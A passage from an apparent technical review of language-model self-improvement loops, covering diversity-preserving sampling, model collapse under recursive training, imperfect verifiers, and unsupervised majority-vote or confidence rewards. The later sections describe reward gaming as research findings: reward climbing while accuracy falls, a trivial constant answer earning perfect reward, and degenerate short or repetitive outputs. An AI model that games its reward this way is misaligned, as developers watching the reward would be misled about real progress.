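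The comparison also suggests when failures are worth keeping. Wu, Li and Liu estimated how often each model's samples were correct before the loop began. DPO beat plain filtering in all eight model-task pairings where this estimate was above one half, and lost in the other four. A model that is usually right has little to learn from more correct examples, but it can still learn from its mistakes. The cut-off of one half isn't reliable, though, because some of the estimates look wrong. One model's estimate was 54% on programming tasks where its greedy accuracy was only 19%.

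Choosing more varied training examples may counter a loop's loss of variety. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tried this in *DIVE*, training Mistral-7B over six rounds of DPO. Their method keeps samples from all earlier rounds, removes extreme outliers, and then picks solutions that differ as much as possible from those already chosen. The table compares DIVE with the ordinary loop, using 50 samples per question and the best round of each run. The variety score is based on the number of distinct word sequences in the correct solutions.

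| Dataset | Loop | Variety score | Accuracy, one sample | Solved within 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 0.309 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| | DIVE | 0.448 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH | Ordinary | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| | DIVE | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE made the solutions more varied without lowering single-sample accuracy, but the model didn't solve more problems within 50 samples. Its score had almost no room to improve on GSM8K, but it fell by two points on MATH, where there was plenty of room. Different wording, or even a different order of steps, doesn't necessarily give the model another way to solve a problem that is hard for it.

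In the ordinary loop, variety fell with each round, and it fell further with 50 samples per question than with 10, even though more samples should catch more rare solutions. The reason may be that the larger sample led to more training. DPO needs at least one correct and one wrong solution to form a pair. If a model is right 95% of the time, 10 samples have a 60% chance of containing no mistake, compared with 8% for 50, so the larger sample produces usable pairs for more questions.

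Despite the loss of variety, the share of problems solved within 50 samples stayed roughly stable over the six rounds. Qin and colleagues conclude that self-improvement mainly re-ranks solutions the model could already produce, which agrees with the sharpening view.

### Asking for different strategies

DIVE chooses among solutions the model has already written. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) instead make the model commit to different strategies before it writes any solutions. To find the tenth-smallest number in a list, for example, a program could sort the whole list, keep track of the ten smallest numbers seen so far, or repeatedly split the list around a chosen value.

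The paper uses two methods to generate a set of strategies. In Verbalized Sampling (VS), adapted from earlier work, the model lists several strategies and estimates the probability of each. In GROOT, which the paper introduces, the model writes out a decision tree of strategies and picks several paths through it. With either method, a second prompt gives the model the problem and one strategy, and asks for a solution written as if the model had thought of the strategy itself. A program discards responses that mention the instruction, then runs the tests. The training examples contain the original problem without the strategy, so the trained model has to find one unprompted.

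The main experiments train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 "frontier" programming problems, which the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table gives average results on frontier problems from two benchmarks that supplied no training data. In "ordinary" sampling, the model is given the plain problem and generates each answer independently.

| Training data | Samples per problem | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
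|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, correct only | 4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, correct only | 64 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary at temperature 1.5, correct only | 64 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, correct only | 4 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| VS, correct only | 4 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| GROOT, incorrect only | 4 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| VS, incorrect only | 4 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

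Training on varied strategies raised pass@8 more than sevenfold, while ordinary sampling raised it only slightly, even with 16 times as many samples. The number of examples can't explain this difference, because VS supplied 194 correct solutions and ordinary sampling at the higher temperature supplied 1,080. On a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, pass@8 rose from 2.0% to 6.4% with GROOT and 8.2% with VS.

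On the full benchmarks, which include easier problems, VS lowered average pass@1 from 21.8% to 20.9% and raised pass@64 from 34.3% to 42.0%. This is roughly the reverse of what RLVR often does at large k. The fall in pass@1 seems to come from a limit on response length. When Gurung and colleagues doubled the limit to about 16,000 tokens, the VS model's pass@1 rose to 22.6%.

The last two rows are the most surprising. Training only on programs that failed their tests still produced about 70% of the gain in pass@8, so most of the benefit came from something other than the verifier's information. Apple's models similarly improved after training on unchecked programs. A failed program can follow a sound strategy and contain just one bug, so a model can still learn from it.

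The new training data is more varied, but it also led to much longer responses. At the shorter limit, 28% of the GROOT model's responses and 33% of the VS model's were cut off, compared with 3% for the base model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer reasoning, or from choosing a plan before writing code. Training on four solutions that all follow the same planned approach would help separate these effects from the effect of variety.

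Training the small model on its own data also beat training it on data from a much stronger teacher. With the longer limit, training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a pass@64 of 13.4% on the frontier problems, compared with 20.1% from training on the small model's own GROOT data and 22.8% from training on its VS data. This advantage appeared only on the two outside benchmarks, and on new problems from the source of the training set, the three models were within about one point of each other at 64 attempts.

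The method also worked on a task without right answers. The model had to plan roughly the next 200 words of a novel, and a plan's score was the percentage by which it reduced a model's perplexity on the real text. For 9.5% of passages, at least one of the base model's 32 plans reduced perplexity by 10% or more. That share was 9.7% with ordinary self-training, 15.0% with GROOT and 16.6% with VS.

### Reaching existing behaviour or creating it

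Some of these solutions were new by the definition based on effective support. The VS model solved more of the frontier problems with eight attempts at each than the base model did with 64. Yet the base model had produced every strategy in the training data in response to a different prompt, so effective support depends on the prompt as well as on the number of samples.

Suppose that on some problem the model tries a greedy algorithm, which never works, 98% of the time and dynamic programming, which works in one attempt out of five, 2% of the time. Its pass rate is 0.4%, so four ordinary samples have a 1.6% chance of including a success. If the model first lists four approaches, including dynamic programming, and tries each once, the chance rises to 20%, because the model could already write the dynamic-programming solution but rarely tried it. Ordinary sampling would need about 56 attempts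 to reach 20%.

The sampling results are consistent with this. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the training problems and ordinary sampling solved 42. Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling at the higher temperature would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT. They assume the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of samples, but it grows more slowly. A curve through their counts for 4 and 64 samples (60 and 379 problems) gives about 17 samples. By either estimate, a modest amount of extra sampling would solve as many problems, though not necessarily the same ones.

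Training may mostly store the effect of the prompt in the weights. The base model with GROOT's strategy prompts solved 8.5% of the training problems in four attempts. Without those prompts, the trained model solved 3.5% of similar test problems in one attempt and 14.1% in eight, which implies roughly 10% in four. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems aren't identical. A proper test would run the base model with the strategy prompts on the test problems. Gurung and colleagues leave inducing varied strategies without training to future work. If the prompted base model matched the trained one, training would have made existing strategies easier to reach. If the trained model did clearly better, it would have learned something that the prompts alone don't bring out.

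Reinforcement learning after self-training gives mixed evidence. Qwen reached a pass@64 of 18.0% on the frontier problems when training started from the GROOT model, compared with 11.4% from the base model. Nemotron improved faster from the GROOT model, but it reached 31.0%, only slightly above the 30.3% from the base model.

The gains also depended on how close the base model already was to solving the problems, since listing more strategies doesn't help when the model can't carry any of them out. On the OJBench benchmark, VS raised the share of medium problems solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 18.5% to 31.8%, but the share of the 117 hard problems only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

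## Repeated rounds and model collapse

Most of the loops described so far ran for only a few rounds. Over many rounds, small losses of content can add up to model collapse. Whether collapse is strong evidence against self-improvement depends on its cause. A model can lose content by chance, because each round trains on a finite sample, or systematically, because the loop favours some outputs over others.

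### Losing rare words by chance

The simplest language model is a list of words with a probability for each. It generates n words, and each word's share of that sample becomes its probability in the next round. As in the four-answer example, each word's share stays the same on average, but a word missing from the sample never appears again.

A sample of 1,000 words misses a word of probability 0.001 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the word is still in the model after one round with probability 0.63. The table shows the chance that a word is still in the model after repeated rounds of 1,000 samples.

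| Starting probability | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant disappears from a small population by luck alone.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates how fast diversity falls in this setup. One measure of diversity is 1 − Σp², the chance that two words drawn from the model are different. Two words drawn from the new model have a 1 in n chance of coming from the same item in the sample of n items, in which case they must match. Otherwise, they are two independent draws from the old model. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round.

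With 1,000 samples per round, 90% of this diversity remains after 100 rounds, although most words that started at a frequency of 1% or less have disappeared. Common words dominate the measure, so it can stay high even as rare words are lost.

If the process continues long enough, only one word is left. Seddik and colleagues prove that the chance of ending on a particular word equals its starting probability. Reaching that point takes between roughly n and n² rounds on average, and their simulations suggest the number is closer to n.

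Drift also affects continuous data. Suppose we fit a normal distribution to 100 samples, draw 100 new samples from the fit, and repeat. The result depends partly on how we estimate the variance. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the sample size gives an estimate that is 1% too low on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 removes this bias, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. The average across runs stays constant because the variance grows a great deal in a few of them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this unbiased estimate, the variance converges to zero with probability one.

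### Drift and selection

Drift has no preferred direction, and larger samples reduce it. With a million samples per round, a word of probability 0.001 would typically stay within about 10% of that value over ten rounds.

Selection shifts the model's outputs in the same direction every round, so its effect compounds even with unlimited samples. If a filter keeps a rare word half as often as other words, the word's share falls from 0.001 to about 0.000001 in ten rounds. Likelihood sharpening compounds in the same way. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that biased sample selection can speed up collapse.

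Selection can also protect rare outputs. Suppose a verifier favours a rare correct answer enough that each copy leads to an average of two copies in the next round. An answer that starts with a single copy then has about an 80% chance of never dying out. If each copy leads to an average of only 1.1 copies, the chance is about 18%.

### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then prompted the tuned model with each 64-token block of the training text to generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process.

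Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity on the task from 115 to 34. In one experiment, later generations trained only on model-written text, and their perplexity rose. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models still did much better than the untuned model. In another experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That experiment used ten passes through the data instead of five, so keeping some original data may not explain the whole difference.

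The damage was obvious in some samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original tuned model wrote more about churches, while the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, as would be expected from sharpening. But they also produced a growing number of passages that the first model would practically never have written. These passages were errors, but they count as new behaviour by the standard of effective support, so a loop can produce new behaviour without improving the model.

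The word-list model can't explain these errors, because it never produces a word that was missing from its training data. Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to two causes besides finite samples. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may fail to find the best approximation the network can represent. Larger samples don't remove either error.

The experiment also combined drift with selection. The models generated text by beam search, which kept the five most likely partial texts at each step and so favoured likely text. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 would have removed that preference.

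### Mixing real and synthetic data

Seddik and colleagues also analysed what happens when each generation trains on the same real examples plus synthetic ones from the latest model. The real examples prevent total collapse, no matter how many rounds follow. They recommend using exponentially less synthetic data than real data to guarantee that the model stays close to one trained only on real data.

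This recommendation is much stricter than necessary. With a vocabulary of 100 words and a million real examples of a single context, the bound allows only seven synthetic examples to keep the expected total change in the word probabilities below 0.1. A direct calculation in the same model gives an expected change below 0.006 even with a million synthetic examples. The change stays small because half of each training set is the original data, which keeps pulling the probabilities back toward those in that data, and because the sampling noise in a million examples is small. The bound is a sufficient condition, so exceeding it doesn't mean the model will collapse.

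Their experiment with a small transformer that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time provides evidence that real data helps. Later generations of the model drifted steadily away from the first when they trained only on synthetic text, but remained stable when they also trained on real text.

### Keeping old data instead of replacing it

In many collapse experiments, each generation's output replaces the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new output to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, starting from scratch with a new model in every round.

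Test error rose for every model when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed the same or fell when data accumulated. Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so the researchers ran a control in which an entirely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. Error still rose, but more slowly. The original stories therefore mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them, so they were "real" only in the sense that they came from outside the loop.

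The experiment also helps separate drift from selection. Replacing the data increased test error even at a temperature of 1, so collapse doesn't require a preference for likely text. Error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3, which adds such a preference.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which each model fits a line or plane to labels generated by earlier models. Every round adds new noise to the labels. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so after m rounds the total is m times the first model's error. If data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, and its contribution to squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is then

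first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. The table compares the two approaches with the growing synthetic dataset. Each figure is a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replace data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
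| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't improve on the first model. A model can lose rare details without a noticeable change in its average error. When the researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved the main kinds of variation, but later models no longer seemed to produce glasses or other accessories. Test error in that experiment also rose slowly, even with accumulation.

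He, Xu and Cheng (2025) explain in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* why these schemes can't beat training on the original data. All the synthetic samples come from one batch of real data, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the true distribution than that batch does.

The outcome changes if new real data arrive every round. He and colleagues found that when each round uses equal amounts of new real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When the task is to estimate a mean, this weight reduces the squared error to 62% of what the latest real batch alone would give, compared with 67% for equal weights. The synthetic data help because they preserve some information from earlier real batches that are no longer available.

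### How fast the samples must grow

If old data aren't available, larger samples can also limit drift. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat each round as a step in a random walk, with shorter steps for larger samples. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the expected squared error after a first fit to n real samples and further fits to n₁, n₂ and so on synthetic samples is

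1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

With a constant sample size, this sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows without limit if the sample size increases in proportion to the round number, which is the middle case in the table. Xu and colleagues show that the sample size must grow faster than that to keep the sum finite. If the sample size doubles every round, the error never exceeds 2/n, but ten rounds of doubling require a final sample about a thousand times as large as the first. Biased estimates need even faster growth because their errors add up in the same direction.

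### When accumulation fails

Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study models fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. They prove that under certain conditions, the fitted parameters stay close to their true values even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per round needs to grow only slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

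Under these conditions, probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, every possible output must keep a probability above zero, and small parameter changes must have detectable effects on the output. Barzilai and Shamir construct models that learn well from real data but fail without these conditions. In one example, the first model is an excellent fit, but the next has a substantial chance of fitting poorly, even though the original data are still in the training set.

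They argue that neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. But large networks seem unlikely to meet the requirement that parameter changes have detectable effects, because many different sets of weights can produce the same output. The theorem may therefore not cover these networks, though that doesn't mean they will collapse.

Several papers from 2026 describe other limits:

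- *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a condition, for normal distributions, on how the model-written share of each new batch may change from round to round.
- *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) examines models of word frequencies. Keeping old data helps when each round adds the same number of samples, but not always when the number grows. Without new information from the true distribution, estimates only get worse.
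- *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers groups of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as nothing it learns from depends on an unstable source.

Zhang and Chen describe a failure that happens before the final model trains. Their system first uses labels from an earlier model to choose which variables to keep. If it drops a relevant variable, later training on the remaining variables can't recover the lost information. Accumulating data helps only if the combined labels rank the relevant variables above the others, since a larger sample just makes a wrong ranking more certain. A filter in a self-improvement loop could cause a similar problem if it consistently rejected a useful type of solution.

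### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern the model's output: variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare content disappears, or content appears that the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in how quickly more training data reduces error.

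The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar problem in an early version of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. In the paper's mathematical example, the error grows without limit because the estimated mean drifts away from the true mean, not because the tails disappear. In its language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first but then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so quality fell without the runaway failure that the mathematical result might suggest.

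They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all their old data after every round, which developers don't do. They still consider the loss of rare content a serious threat. This loss is also the definition of model collapse most relevant to self-improvement loops, because a loop can raise average accuracy while losing unusual solutions.

### What an imperfect verifier can do

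None of these schemes checks whether the synthetic data are any good. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, added a verifier and asked how accurate it has to be. Their theory covers simple two-class problems with unlimited synthetic data. If a share p of the synthetic labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, training succeeds when p is below

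p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The threshold p\* is the share of wrong labels before filtering at which the filtered data contain equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. With no verifier, p\* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 0.75. Below the threshold, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate, and above it the model learns the opposite of every correct label. This sudden switch depends on having two classes and unlimited data.

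To test the idea on a harder task, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 correct examples, the model's single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. But the model couldn't identify those answers itself. The candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2% of matrices.

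A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original model. When a perfect verifier selected the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Even a poor verifier helped, since the trained model began to beat the original at a p\* of about 0.65. A verifier at that level keeps every good answer but also about 54% of the bad ones, which raises the share of good answers in the training data only from 20% to about 32%.

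They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, using one eighth of a dataset of human-written summaries. The model then summarised every article in the dataset. Training on the best eighth of its summaries, chosen by comparison with the human ones, gave better results than training on the entire human-written set. This is a large improvement, but it still depended on human data to select the summaries.

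Without an answer key, choosing the summaries to which Llama-2 itself gave the highest average probability per token also produced a model better than the original. Using Llama-3 as the judge worked no better than choosing at random, although Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2. Feng and colleagues think self-selection helped because the model was choosing among articles, including many that were not in the first training set. Self-selection didn't help in the eigenvalue test, where the model chose among answers to the same problem.

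In these experiments, "collapse" means that after a single round of training on synthetic data, a model does worse than the model that generated the data. The results show that a weak verifier can make synthetic data useful, but the experiments don't test whether errors build up over many rounds.

### What applies to self-improvement loops

Unlike most collapse experiments, self-improvement loops usually filter their data, start from a pre-trained model and run for a few rounds, and some keep earlier data. Theorems about endless rounds therefore have little bearing on a loop that stops after five rounds.

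Chance losses can still matter within a few rounds, because the relevant sample size is the number of answers per problem. If a model writes four answers to each problem and training copies their frequencies exactly, an average of 32% of the original diversity remains after four rounds (0.75⁴). With 50 answers per problem, 89% remains after six rounds. A real network should lose less, because it doesn't copy the frequencies exactly and can learn a rare method from other problems.

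RLVR runs for many more steps, but each step changes the model only slightly. In the word-list model, a hundred steps, each moving 1% of the way toward a fresh sample of eight answers, lose about as much diversity as one complete refit to 800 answers. An answer missing from one sample loses only 1% of its probability, so it can return later. This suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the diversity lost in RLVR.

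Results from rejection-sampling loops are also evidence against drift as the cause of lost variety. In Qin and colleagues' ordinary DPO loop, variety fell further with larger samples, possibly because the larger samples led to more training. The tail narrowing that Ding and colleagues found is also partly due to selection. A cleaner test would vary the number of samples per problem while keeping the amount of training fixed. Losses from drift should shrink as the number of samples increases, while losses from selection should remain.

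Shumailov and colleagues started from a pre-trained model and still saw collapse, so starting from one doesn't prevent it. Retaining the original data is better protection, but it helps preserve only what that data contains. Human-written solutions can preserve the methods they use, but not a rare method that the model found in an earlier round. Keeping the model's correct solutions from every round would preserve such methods too.

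An outside verifier makes the biggest difference, because every verdict adds information. The result that estimates only get worse without new information therefore doesn't apply to the model's accuracy. It still applies to the balance among correct answers, because a pass-or-fail check provides no information about that balance. So a loop with a reliable check can become more accurate each round while it loses rare correct methods. In a closed loop, where the model's own judgements decide what it trains on, mistakes in those judgements can also build up.

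## Can the model supply its own check?

In a closed loop, the model that writes the answers also judges them. This removes the need for an answer key, so the model can train on problems for which nobody has one. The loop can work only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

### The generation-verification gap

The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in a model's outputs when the model filters them by its own judgement. Song and colleagues studied it in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. Acting as its own verifier, it accepts a share r of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

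pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

and the gap is this figure minus p. With p = 0.4, r = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the accepted answers are 67% correct, so the gap is 27 points. If r equals f, the gap is zero however many answers the model rejects, and the filter gives the loop no information about correctness.

Each round of exact filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by r/f. In the example, accuracy would rise from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. It would approach 100% if the verifier's mistakes were random, but a model that judges itself tends to repeat its misconceptions. If it always rates a particular wrong answer highest on a fifth of the problems, extra rounds make that answer more common on those problems, and overall accuracy can't rise above 80%.

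The measured gap can be small. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, gave Google's Gemma 3 4B model 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions to logic puzzles. The model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. After one round of training on its own judgements, it accepted 31 correct solutions and only 9 wrong ones. Training improved the model's judgement as well as its answers, so the gap at the start doesn't determine what later rounds can achieve.

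### When the majority is wrong

Many closed loops use *majority voting*. The model answers a problem several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training rewards every response that matches it.

Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.45, the right one has 0.40, and other answers share the remaining 0.15. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If training reaches the exact optimum in each round with a penalty of β = 1, the wrong answer's odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, per round.

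| Round | Wrong answer that wins the vote | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.94 while true accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.04. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. As in the four-answer example, the same rule would have helped if the right answer had started ahead.

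With a small sample, the result of the vote also depends partly on luck. In 64 independent answers, the right answer would outnumber the wrong one about a third of the time, and a few such votes early in training could make it the more common answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can also earn a perfect reward by answering "0" to every problem. The paper's method, CoVo, therefore checks the reasoning as well as the answer. After each step of a solution, it measures which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. In correct solutions, this tends to settle early on the solution's own final answer, while in wrong ones it keeps changing for longer. CoVo rewards the steadier pattern and adds a bonus for exploration.

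CoVo raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH500 from 47.0% to 51.2%, nearly matching the 51.8% from GRPO with true labels. However, even training with true labels gained less than five points on this benchmark. CoVo still relies on the model's own probabilities, so a wrong answer can earn a high reward if the model reasons toward it consistently.

### Votes, entropy and confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a unified account of these methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They use *unsupervised RLVR* to mean reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without human-provided labels. They call a reward *intrinsic* if it comes entirely from the model. Some intrinsic rewards measure agreement between samples, as voting does. Others measure confidence, for example through the probability of the whole response or low entropy in the next-token predictions.

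They argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution. Majority voting amounts to reward reweighting with a vote in place of the answer key. Repeated exact updates therefore leave only the responses that reach the original majority answer. The confidence rewards extend the log-probability self-reward that Huang and colleagues analysed.

The theorem covers one problem at a time and assumes that the majority answer never changes. Under those conditions, a trained model's single answers can't be more accurate than the base model's majority vote. One of the paper's experiments exceeded this limit. In it, He and colleagues trained two models by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, then tested them on the same problems.

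| Model | Base model, vote over 1,024 answers | Trained model, single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Training must have changed the leading answer on some problems, probably because the model uses the same weights for every problem. He and colleagues conclude that the trained models can solve a broader range of problems. That doesn't follow, because the base models might already have produced the same correct answers in a minority of their samples. Pass@k would show this, but a vote hides it. The gains also amount to only about three and five problems, and the model family may have seen such problems before.

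### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiments, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with true answers on three competition benchmarks, but later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

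The failures differed with the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Voting degraded more slowly.

The team trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward, to see whether training corrected mistakes or only reinforced the model's existing answers. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its original greedy answer.

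Training on any of six problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong still corrected two problems outside the training set. But those were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model was already close to solving both, so they are weak evidence of how often such transfer happens.

Model size didn't prevent collapse either. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed sooner than its 3-billion-parameter version. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR with true answers. This fits the idea that both methods work best when the model is already more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

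### Why more training problems can be worse

He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed, even though more data usually makes training more stable. Training on the smallest set didn't collapse even when the researchers chose problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong, and scores on two outside benchmarks still rose. Correct labels can't explain that improvement, which resembles the gains from random rewards.

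He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the base model was about twice as large for the model trained on 512 problems as for the one trained on 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more specific mechanism. In a simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

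zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v might be a preference for a certain number or answer format. Half the problems initially lean toward + and half toward −. With three votes per problem, the average push toward + on a problem where + has probability p is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.62 on every problem, the pushes toward + and − cancel and v doesn't move. Now suppose chance moves v slightly toward +, so that the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.65 on the + problems and falls to 0.59 on the − problems. The formula gives a push of 0.068 on the first group and 0.044 on the second. The net push is now toward +, which moves v further that way. This feedback continues until the preferred answer's probability is above about 0.79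 on most problems. Beyond that point, the push weakens as confidence grows, and a shared tilt shrinks.

The outcome is therefore a race. If each problem becomes confident in its own answer quickly enough, the shared tilt has no time to grow. With more problems, each one receives a smaller share of the training, so it stays uncertain for longer. The shared parameter receives a push from every batch, whichever problems are in it. Ding shows that the critical number of problems is roughly

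ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F\*/F₀])

where δ is the size of the initial random tilt, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. For λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, simulations put the threshold at 536 problems. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, the reward approached 1, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Halving λ makes the threshold about four times as high.

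Ding then trained a small transformer, without labels, to decide which half of a six-digit sequence had the larger sum. A version built so that no parameter could push every answer the same way never collapsed. Restoring such a parameter brought the collapse back, which is good evidence that shared parameters can cause it. Predictions from the initial network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

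A bonus for giving the two answers equally often stopped the transformer from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another rule that balanced the answers but was unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test pre-trained language models, so the explanation for He and colleagues' threshold remains a hypothesis.

### Logic puzzles with and without labels

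Problems with exact answers make it easiest to measure how much a model loses by judging itself. Qi and colleagues used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must use their statements to work out who does which. In most runs, models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

The model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of its verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers discarded the rest, paired good solutions with bad ones, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The true-label runs used the same method, except that an exact check against the answer replaced the model's verdicts.

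They also tried three extensions. One repeated the loop for three rounds, and another moved from easier puzzles to ones with four or five people. In the third, the model wrote feedback on a rejected solution and revised it, for up to four rounds. Each training pair consisted of a rejected solution and an accepted revision that followed it. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 3 4B.

| Training | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
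|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Own verdicts with revision | 42.2% | 17.1% |
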